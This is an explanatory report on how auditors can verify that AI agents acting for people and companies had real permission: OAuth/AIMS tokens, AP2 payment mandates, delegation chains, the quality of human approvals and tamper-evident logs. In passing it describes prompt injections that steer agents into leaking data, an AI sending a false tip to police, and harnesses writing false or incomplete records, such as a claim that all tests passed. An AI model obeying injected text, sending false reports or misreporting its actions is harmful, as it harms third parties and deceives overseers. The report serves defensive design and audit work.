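OAuth is the protocol behind the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use it for AI agents. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted the draft and renamed it AIMS. The draft is still a work in progress and is not legally binding.

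When a user delegates a task, permission passes to the agent in five steps:

1. The agent works out what access it needs and sends the user's browser to the authorisation server.
2. The user signs in to the server, preferably with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and approves the access.
3. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
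5. The agent presents the token to a service, such as a bank's payment interface. The service checks the token's signature or asks the server whether the token is still active, and then allows or refuses the request.

The token has separate fields for the agent, the user, the intended service and the access the user approved (the scope), so a service can tell the agent's actions from the user's. The agent never needs the user's password. AIMS also bars the language model itself from accessing any credentials, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal them.

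The server's own record of the approval is the most useful part for an auditor, because the agent and its harness cannot write to it. In the manufacturer's case, the record would show which login approved the payables agent's access, when, and with what scope. It would not show whether that manager was entitled to delegate authority for €50,000. If the scope is as broad as "make payments", the auditor learns little more from it than from the list of access rights.

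Agents can also obtain tokens without a user's involvement. These tokens are just as valid technically, but they aren't evidence that a person approved anything. An auditor should therefore find out how the agent obtained each token.

### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

Many agents pause before a sensitive step and ask the user to confirm it. Under AIMS, these confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorisation server. For example, the server could send a push notification to the user's phone, so that the answer does not pass through the agent. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the protocol they suggest for this is poorly suited to confirmations in the middle of a task.

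*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show why the rule matters. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires a grant for each email with an attachment, and the grant must include the recipient and a hash of the file (a short code that changes if the file does).

On 4 March, the authorisation server logs a user's approval of an email at 10:02:11, and the firm's mail gateway delivers it four seconds later. The recipient and the hash match in both systems. On 6 March, the agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under the same user's account, but the authorisation server has no record of approval for this email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's statement is false.

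The only record that the user clicked "confirm" on 6 March comes from the agent's own software, and a faulty or manipulated agent could have written the same line without any click. The earlier email has better support because three separately written records agree on what the user approved and what the gateway delivered.

### The details that AIMS leaves out

AIMS sets seven minimum requirements for audit records. A record of the €48,200 payment that met them all could show that the payables agent, acting for the finance manager, asked the bank's payment service to create a payment at 14:05 under reference 7731. It would also show that the service allowed the request, that the agent's risk status was normal, and that nobody had since revoked its access.

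This record contains no amount, payee or account number. It would be the same whether the agent sent €4.82 to the supplier or €48,200 to a fraudster. Zhao identifies this gap and suggests adding the details of the action to the AIMS minimum. Companies can already record them voluntarily, and OWASP, a software security organisation, asks them to in its guidance. However, a company could comply with the minimum and still be unable to show whether a particular payment was within the agent's permission.

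**Transaction tokens** supply some of the missing details. An access token usually works for many transactions, so a thief who finds one in a log file could use it to make a larger payment. To prevent this, a service can exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token before passing the request to its internal systems. The new token contains a unique transaction number and details such as the amount, and those systems will reject it for any other amount.

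This resembles dynamic linking in payment law, except that the user may not see the details. The transaction token can show that nobody changed the amount after the request reached the service, but if the user approved only general access to payments, it does not show that they approved €48,200. SPT-Txn, a separate proposal submitted to the IETF, would issue all authority this way, with each token valid for a few seconds and one declared action. That would limit what a thief could do with a stolen token, but an agent already deceived by a forged letter would declare the wrong account number from the start.

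Tokens are also poor long-term records. They expire quickly, and AIMS advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, for security and privacy reasons. An auditor nine months later may find only that identifier or hash and need the authorisation server's records to learn what the token allowed.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a more durable record called a Permit. Before a request goes out, the system signs a record of its decision to allow, deny or challenge the request, along with a hash of the request's exact contents. A second record, made at closure, contains a hash of what the system sent. If the two hashes match, nobody changed the contents between the decision and the dispatch. An auditor who has the original request can recalculate the hash and confirm that the decision covered the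 amount and account number in that request.

The Permit records the system's decision, which may have come from an automatic rule. The format has an optional field for the user the agent acted for, but Munoz reports that the existing implementation leaves it empty. A Permit from that software could therefore prove exactly which payment the system allowed, but not who gave permission. If the company stored the manager's grant with each Permit, the two records together would show both.

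### Mandates that travel with the payment

With OAuth, an outsider usually depends on the authorisation server for proof of what the user approved, whereas a signed mandate is a document that anyone with the right public key can check. The best-documented example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant for shopping.

Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires ordinary code, not a language model, to make all the checks. When the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

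1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout document with the items and the price.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app that runs without a language model, shows the customer the purchase.
3. The customer authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the means of payment.
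4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the customer's wallet or another credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so an attacker can't use the payment mandate for a different basket. According to the documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. In a dispute, the parties can gather the mandates and receipts and check that the hashes match.

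If the customer will be away, they sign open mandates, which set conditions instead of naming one purchase. The conditions can include a maximum price, a list of sellers and acceptable products. An open mandate also contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The merchant and the payment firms then check the closed mandate against the open one.

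An open mandate would solve the practical problem with the train ticket to Vienna, whatever its status in payment law. On Monday, the customer could sign a mandate for one ticket at up to €120 from any of three named railways. On Thursday night, the agent could buy an €89 ticket from one of those railways without asking the customer again. A purchase from an unknown reseller would fail the check.

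### Who holds the signing key?

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two ways of signing for the customer. The customer can sign with a key tied to a credential from an issuer that merchants trust, such as a bank. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can obtain the customer's consent on its own screen and sign with its own key.

Agent providers will probably prefer to sign approvals themselves because customers then need no credential, but this produces weaker evidence. If the customer denies having approved a purchase, the signature only proves that the provider's system recorded an approval, and the provider's agent may have made the mistake. AP2 requires the provider to keep the key away from the agent, but a merchant can't tell from the signature whether it did. AP2 also allows one company to perform all the roles, so an outsider might receive four matching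 records all written by that company.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, still a draft at version 0.1, is a similar scheme. It links several layers of credentials, in the same format as AP2's, into a chain meant to prove that the agent stayed within the scope a human had delegated. Mastercard designed it to work with other companies' wallets and payment networks.

Google and Mastercard have contributed both schemes to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, so the two card networks may adopt a common mandate format. Auditors would then not have to learn a different set of fields for each network.

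### A record for the €48,200 payment

AP2's payment mandate can also illustrate the manufacturer's case, if the supplier sends its invoice as a signed checkout. Suppose the finance manager signs an open mandate for June, and the payables agent later signs a closed mandate for the disputed payment:

| Field | Sample entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Open mandate, signed for the manager** | | |
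| Amount range | At most 5,000,000 cents, in euros | The payment is within the €50,000 limit |
| Allowed payees | The approved suppliers | This supplier is on the list |
| Recurrence | On demand, up to 500 times | The agent may use the mandate more than once |
| Agent's key | The payables agent's public key | This agent's key signed the closed mandate |
| Issued and expires | 1 June and 30 June | The mandate had not expired |
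| **Closed mandate, signed by the agent** | | |
| Transaction ID | Hash of the supplier's signed invoice | The payment belongs to this invoice |
| Payee | The supplier's ID, name and website | The payee matches the list |
| Payment amount | 4,820,000 cents, in euros | The agent requested exactly €48,200 |
| Payment instrument | The manufacturer's business account | The money came from the permitted account |
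| Hash of the open mandate | A code calculated from the manager's mandate | The agent relied on this mandate and not another |

This is much better evidence than a list of access rights, but it omits the one value in dispute, the supplier's account number. AP2's payee field holds an ID, a name and a website. That is usually enough for a card purchase, because the merchant's payment processor knows where to send the money. In a bank transfer, the mandate could pass every check even if the money went to a fraudster's account.

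The supplier could put its account number in the signed invoice, which the transaction ID would then cover. A fraudster who edited the manufacturer's supplier file could not forge the supplier's signature. But the bank normally receives only the payment mandate, so it would see a hash instead of the number. To check the number, it would need either the invoice or an extra field in the mandate, and AP2 lets developers add properties and conditions. The fraudster might also persuade the manufacturer to accept a new public key for the supplier, so changes of key need the same independent verification as changes of bank details.

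AP2 also has no standard condition that an invoice must be "approved", and the mandate does not show whether the manager was entitled to delegate €50,000 of spending. The signature remains valid even if the manager withdraws permission on 12 June. A service can check with an OAuth server whether a token is still active, but AP2 mostly leaves the shopping agent to manage active mandates. AP2 recommends giving mandates the shortest possible lifetime, and its sample mandates last one hour. A mandate for all of June would be convenient but would need a separate cancellation system.

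Small ambiguities in a mandate can be expensive. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50 dollars. If a bank's software read the manager's limit of 5,000,000 cents (€50,000) as euros, it would let the agent pay up to €5 million.

### Why one missing value prevents proof

Zhao proves, under a simple model of an audit, that the company's own records cannot make up for the missing account number.

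Suppose the company claims that a person approved every payment, including the account number. An auditor applies a rule to the records that gives one of three verdicts: "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it gives "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Records kept by independent systems, such as the authorisation server, are accurate and the company cannot alter them, but the company's own log may contain an approval that nobody gave.

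According to Corollary 2 in Zhao's paper, no sound rule can return "supported" if, for even one payment, the independent records do not show that a person approved every required value.

The proof compares two possible histories. In history A, the manager approved €48,200 to the account that received it. In history B, the manager approved €48,200 to the supplier but never approved that account. The authorisation server recorded only the amount and the supplier's name, so its record is the same in both. The company's log can also be the same, because the company could write "account approved" in either case. If R stands for all the records and f for the auditor's rule:

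R(A) = R(B), so f(R(A)) = f(R(B))

The rule must return the same verdict for both histories, but "supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". If the company's claim is false, "supported" is wrong anyway, which completes the proof.

The logic is simple and hard to dispute, but the standard is stricter than the reasonable assurance that financial auditors look for, because a sound rule must never be wrong. An auditor who sees 300 earlier payments to the same account could reasonably conclude that the manager probably approved this one too. Zhao's model leaves out such judgements, along with sampling and materiality. The result matters more when someone disputes a single payment to a new account, since there is no history to rely on.

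The model also assumes that any approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder, so a thief with the manager's passkey would count as the manager. Proof in this model requires independent records of every value, but in practice those records are not always enough.

The corollary applies to whichever values the policy says a person must approve, so it doesn't require a person to approve each payment separately. If the policy allows any payment of up to €50,000 to listed accounts, the independent record needs to show that a person approved the limit and the list. The agent can then make hundreds of payments, and the auditor can check each one against both. A policy that lists suppliers only by name can't protect the account number, however good the records are.

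### When agents delegate to other agents

The manufacturer's orchestrating agent might pass the payment to a second agent, which uses a third to submit it to the bank. The bank may see only the third agent's key. To verify the permission, an outsider has to trace it back through every agent to the manager.

As with agents that create other agents, no agent in the chain should receive more authority than the one before it. If A₀ is the set of actions the manager permitted, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets passed to the three agents:

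A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

Suppose the manager permits payments of up to €50,000 to approved suppliers in June. The orchestrator could then permit the second agent to pay this supplier up to €48,200 today, and the second agent could permit the third to submit only that payment. If the third agent changed the account number, its request would fall outside A₃, even if the new account belonged to another approved supplier.

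An outsider has to compare every condition of an agent's permission with its parent's, not just the amount. Permission to pay €20,000 to anyone is not narrower than permission to pay €50,000 to approved suppliers, because it allows payments the manager had ruled out. The outsider also has to check totals separately, because an orchestrator with a monthly budget of €50,000 could create ten agents with budgets of €50,000 each. Each agent would pass the comparison with its parent, but together they could spend €500,000. The agents' budgets should therefore add up to no more than the orchestrator's own.

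In Munoz's proposal, each Permit can refer to a parent Permit, and the verifier uses a declared method of comparison to check that the child grants no more authority than its parent. The verifier must not accept the chain just because the tokens look consistent. The existing software enforces this limit when it issues a Permit, but an outsider can check only the fields that the comparison method makes public. If those fields omit the account number, the outsider can't confirm that each agent kept to the right account.

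The record must also keep the original principal visible at each step. OAuth helps by keeping the user and the agent in separate fields, so a system can replace the agent's name at each step while leaving the manager's in place. But if the system records only the latest agent, an auditor will not see who passed on the authority in between. Several drafts would preserve the whole delegation chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) combines an "actor chain", which records who delegated to whom, with a second chain that records what each agent produced and how others changed it. The second chain could reveal which agent introduced a wrong account number. Another draft, IETF (2026), puts the scope, limits, validity period and delegation chain into one structure, and cites guidance that an agent's authority should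 never exceed that of the human who granted it.

These are early proposals. Under AP2, the main payment scheme, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current version does not cover this. A company that uses chains of agents for payments today would have to build this part of the record itself.

### Proving permission without revealing everything

A full chain of permissions contains information that outsiders may not need. The supplier that receives €48,200 has no reason to see the manufacturer's other suppliers or the manager's spending limit.

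AP2 deals with part of this through selective disclosure. Before signing, the software replaces each supplier on the list with a hash computed from the supplier's details and a random value. The agent later reveals the details and the random value for only one supplier. The bank recalculates the hash and finds it in the signed list, which proves this supplier was on it. The random values prevent the bank from identifying the others by guessing names and hashing them.

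Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true, can hide even more. An agent could use one to prove that €48,200 was below the manager's signed limit without revealing the limit, or that every agent in a chain had received equal or narrower authority without naming the agents.

Zero-knowledge proofs are probably more useful to trading partners than to auditors, who usually need to see who gave the permission and check whether that person was entitled to give it. They also can't make up for poor records. If a manager never approved an account number, the proof can show only that the payment met the conditions the manager did approve.

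### Permission to spend and the purpose of the purchase

A payment can fit every limit in a signed mandate and still be one the customer never wanted. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, wants to add a layer that covers the customer's intent, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

AP2's checkout mandate partly solves this problem. In the printer ink case, an open checkout mandate could list the product codes of the cartridges that fit the customer's printer, and the merchant would have to reject any others. AP2's designers argue that such conditions limit the damage even if an attacker manipulates the agent.

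However, the agent itself drafts the mandate. If it looks up the wrong printer, it will list the wrong cartridges, and the customer may sign without noticing. The merchant's check will then succeed, because the purchase matches the mandate. AP2 does not specify how an agent should turn a request into conditions, and AIMS treats translating a user's goal into access requirements as out of scope. Both designs can therefore produce strong evidence of what the user approved, but the user is approving the agent's interpretation of the request.

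Some purposes can't be written as simple conditions. Software can compare a price with a limit, but applying a rule against disclosing identifying information in an email depends on what the text means. According to Zhao, structured records can't settle whether such a rule was followed. When Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a mandate allowing it to submit forms on public websites could have passed every signature check.

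This is a good reason not to treat a valid mandate as the end of a dispute, but the signature can still settle whether the customer approved these cartridges at this price. The parties would then be left to argue about whether the agent had understood the request, and for that they need the customer's original words. AP2's payment mandate has no field for them, and AP2's designers want to keep conversations with the agent private. The agent's provider could store the request separately and put only its hash in the mandate. The merchant would learn nothing from the hash, but in a dispute an outsider could use it to confirm that the provider had not rewritten the request, then compare the request with the purchase.

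## When does a human approval show a real decision?

A signed mandate or an authorisation server's record can prove that someone used the finance manager's login to approve a payment at 14:05, but not that the manager looked at the payment. A manager who gets hundreds of requests a day from the payables agent may approve them without reading them, and the records would look the same as if the manager had checked every account number.

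Automation bias is one reason this happens. It leads people to discount information that contradicts a machine's output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A manager might notice that a supplier's account number has changed and approve the payment anyway because the agent recommended it. Approval fatigue is another reason. After many requests, people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fatigued manager might never notice the new account number.

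### How often do people catch a bad request?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That may be reasonable, since most commands are probably harmless. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully, or just want the work done differently.

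Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the late group may also have contained more people who click quickly, since each tester saw only one dangerous command.

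Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results when it made that reviewer the default, so it had a stake in how the comparison came out. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with nothing at stake may check less carefully than a finance manager would.

Research on experts gives that objection some support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four of the latter, experts did tasks that matched their real work.

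Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

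The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). These experts had made their own estimates before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. A company could copy this order for large payments by asking the approver to look up the supplier's account number before the screen shows the agent's number.

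People also catch some kinds of error more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables in company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without applying the task's rules. A finance manager would probably notice a mistyped amount more readily than a payment that breaks the policy on changed bank details.

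Participants in the same experiment flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct value for each one they flagged. A company that requires a written reason for every rejection, but only a click for an approval, may discourage rejections in the same way.

### What the reviewer can see

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a bad request if the screen leaves out what makes it bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a request that shows only those two details looks harmless.

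The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
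| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The gap between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the shortest description, these volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. This is probably partly because half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers more reason to be suspicious than a manager who sees one bad payment a month.

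Many real agents still use the least informative format. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in products show a raw command on a single line.

### What auditors look for behind a signature

Auditors faced this problem long before AI agents. In a management review control, a manager examines a report or an estimate and judges whether it is reasonable, for example by comparing actual spending with the budget. A signature is weak evidence that the manager did so.

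The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) has a separate heading for these controls in its list of common audit deficiencies. In its examples, audit teams did not evaluate "the specific review procedures" that the manager had performed. PCAOB inspectors made the same criticism of KPMG in a May report (PCAOB, 2026) and of PwC in a June report (PCAOB, 2026).

In one of the KPMG cases, an industrial company required someone to test and approve changes to an IT system before they went live. KPMG chose this control for testing but did not evaluate how the reviewer decided that the changes had been properly tested and approved. As a result, its test of an automated purchasing control that relied on the system's data was also insufficient. If auditors do not examine how a reviewer approved a new prompt or model, their tests of an agent's controls could be insufficient for the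 same reason.

In another case, the control was a review of who could access recovery information for customers' assets. The inspectors expected KPMG to evaluate how the reviewers had judged whether that access and its length were reasonable. They also expected the firm to test controls over the accuracy and completeness of the reports the reviewers used. These findings are criticisms of the auditor, so the reviews themselves may have been good.

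According to the consultancy Continental Risk Advisors, audit files often omit the criteria the reviewer applied, the threshold for follow-up, and what happened to items that reached it. Moss Adams' *Unlocking Audit Success* (2025) recommends dividing a broad review into specific checks and documenting them as they happen.

For the manufacturer's €48,200 payment, a good record might show that the approval screen displayed the old and new account numbers and the date of the change. It might also show that the manager asked the clerk who had confirmed the change, as company policy required for any account changed in the previous 30 days, and that the clerk attached a note of a call to the supplier's known number. An auditor could check that call against the phone records. This exchange would be evidence of a real decision, because a manager who quickly clicked "approve" would not have asked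 the question.

### Signs of a real review

Most approvals raise no questions, so an auditor also needs evidence about the reviewer's work as a whole. Five signs are practical to record:

| Sign | What to keep or measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen displayed | A copy of the screen, or the exact data and layout version | The reviewer may not have read it |
| Time spent | Seconds from opening each request to deciding | The window may be open while the reviewer does something else |
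| Rejection rate | Rejections, questions and corrections, by type of request | A good agent gives a careful reviewer little to reject |
| Seeded errors caught | The share of deliberately planted bad requests that the reviewer stops | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Workload | Requests per reviewer per day, and the hours available | Enough time does not guarantee enough attention |

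Suppose the manager approves 400 payments in a day at nine seconds each, which adds up to one hour of review. Nine seconds is realistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants spent 3,414.6 seconds on 381 permission requests, or about nine seconds each.

A manager who spends an hour a day approving 400 payments gives each one an average of nine seconds, which is barely enough to read a payee and an amount. At the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best screen, 400 approvals would take about three hours and 40 minutes. The auditor can compare these totals with the manager's calendar. If the manager was in meetings for all but 20 minutes of the day, each payment got at most three seconds on average.

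The time spent on a review is better evidence that it was poor than that it was good. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. The researchers found a link between slower work and greater accuracy only after adjusting for other factors, such as participants' age and attitudes to AI.

The rejection rate is similarly limited as evidence. If four of the 400 payments are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of the payments and one who reads nothing rejects none. An auditor could hardly distinguish the two reviewers by one day's rejection rate.

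Planting errors is a much better way to test whether approvals reflect real decisions. If the company plants 20 bad payments over a month and the manager stops three, the review is clearly not working. If the manager stops all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true catch rate for errors of that kind is at least 86%. The planted payments should include policy breaches as well as typing errors, and some should come late in a long session. The payment system must block any planted payment that the manager approves.

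### Each action, a batch or a standing limit?

**Approving each action** gives the most direct evidence, because the person sees the actual payee and amount. It suits actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a confidential file. It also did best in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these.

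However, 18 requests are too few to cause much fatigue. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

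**Approving a defined batch** means deciding on a fixed list, such as the 62 supplier payments due on Friday. The manager can see the total, sort by new accounts and spot an invoice that someone has split in two. The approval is still specific if the list identifies every payment and any later change to the list cancels the approval. The higher rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people engage more with a larger decision, although those plans were for writing software, not making payments. The manager may still check only the total and the first few lines, so the record should show which items the manager opened.

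**A standing limit with exceptions** lets the agent make routine payments and sends only unusual ones to a person. If the rules flag 12 of the 400 payments, a reviewer with an hour has five minutes for each. Some experienced users already divide their attention this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* no longer approves individual steps in his own coding, but goes back to approving them when the agent's work affects other teams.

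Yan's results show how a standing limit can fail. Another group of participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. They blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask", which only postpones the decision, for 114 of their 140 rules, and when those actions came back to them, they approved 66.8%. Users can also make "allow" rules far too broad. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and it considers many of those rules practically unlimited.

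The best arrangement for the manufacturer is probably a standing limit for known suppliers, enforced by the payment system, with batch review of larger routine payments and individual approval for new or changed accounts. The manager makes much of the decision when setting the standing limit, so that approval needs the same scrutiny. The manager should see examples of past payments that the limit would have allowed, and the company should keep those examples with the mandate.

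An automated reviewer can narrow the list further, but like any AI checker, it has no authority of its own to grant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Can a record show that someone understood?

Two managers could spend 40 seconds on the same screen, ask the same question and approve the same payment. Their records would be identical even if one understood that the supplier's account had changed and the other thought the issue was the invoice number.

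Reviewers' own accounts can't establish whether an approval was a real decision. Yan's participants reported high control under every arrangement, including the one in which they blocked the least. A short test after each approval would help a little, but even with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, about 18% of answers to comprehension questions were wrong. Reviewers can also guess correctly. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but a log can't record whether they do.

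Even when an approval contradicts what a person said earlier, it can be hard to tell whether it was a real decision. Yan's participants received 56 requests to approve actions they had previously said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have clicked without thinking.

Seeded errors measure how well a reviewer usually performs, so they can't show what happened in one disputed approval. A manager who catches 95% of planted errors may have been distracted when the €48,200 payment appeared. But authorisation doesn't generally depend on understanding. A manager who approves a payment without reading it has usually still authorised it, as has the customer who clicks on the wrong cartridges. The company should therefore keep its evidence of who approved a payment separate from its evidence of how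 well that person reviews, and should not present an approval as proof that the person reviews well.

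## Can an auditor trust a log that the agent's own software writes?

The harness often writes the log that holds evidence about an approval, such as what the screen displayed and when the manager clicked. A single fault in the harness can therefore affect both an action and its record. Developers often respond by sealing the log cryptographically, but a log with an intact seal can still be incomplete, as the manufacturer's missing 401st payment showed.

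### What a sealed log can detect

The usual seal is a hash chain, in which the software calculates each hash, or fingerprint, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the manufacturer's payables agent makes three payments in one day:

h(1) = H(h(0), "€1,150 to a printer")

h(2) = H(h(1), "€48,200 to a supplier")

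h(3) = H(h(2), "€620 to a courier")

An auditor checks the log by recalculating the fingerprints. If someone has changed €48,200 to €4,820, the result no longer matches h(2). *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format submitted to the IETF, requires verifiers to flag the log as tampered if any fingerprint fails to match.

A person who can edit the whole file can still change the amount and then recalculate h(2) and h(3). If the harness also signs each entry, that person also needs the harness's private key. Neither method reveals that someone has deleted the last entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a cut-off log looks like a complete, shorter one.

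At each checkpoint, the company sends the log's latest fingerprint and number of entries to someone it doesn't control, such as its outside auditor. After that, it can't change or delete the entries already logged without being noticed, but it can still rewrite anything added since the last checkpoint. A company that sends a checkpoint every midnight has several hours to alter the record of an afternoon payment.

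A dishonest company could also keep two versions of its log and send different checkpoints to different auditors. To detect this, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, have auditors compare the checkpoints they receive, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. With their tree-shaped version of the chain, proving that an event is in a log of 80 million events takes about 3 KB of data, compared with 800 MB for an ordinary chain.

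In the three-payment example, the methods would detect the following:

| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with signed entries | Outside checkpoint after entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone later changes the amount in entry 2 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changes it and recalculates the fingerprints | Missed | Detected, unless they have the key | Detected |
| Someone later deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
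| The harness never records the €48,200 payment | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The harness records a false amount from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If the harness never records the €48,200 payment, the other two entries still form a valid chain. If it records €4,820 from the start, the chain protects the wrong amount. Designers of such logs often acknowledge these limits. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could "insert garbage", and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

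### The Hearsay study

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what an outsider can learn from the records that real harnesses write in *Hearsay*. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other 13 had no such log.

A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators did not check this property, and the sample excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

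The researchers then made one harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph saying that every test had passed. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Records can also be misleading without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent refuses them and records neither the calls nor its refusal. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, mostly for this reason or because the harness rejected one of the values in the call. An auditor would still want to know about refused calls, since they could include an attempt to pay an unapproved account.

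### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Dai and colleagues gave the records to three AI models and to human volunteers. The readers had to identify the fault the agent was trying to fix. In a separate test, they had to say whether someone had altered the record. For that test, the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records:

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records |
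|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. Even Claude's false-alarm rate of 5% would be a problem in practice. If 100 of a company's 10,000 records were false, at the same rates Claude would flag 49 of them and 495 genuine ones, so only 9% of its flags would be right.

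Omissions were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply but also 5 of 13 faithful ones, and DeepSeek did no better.

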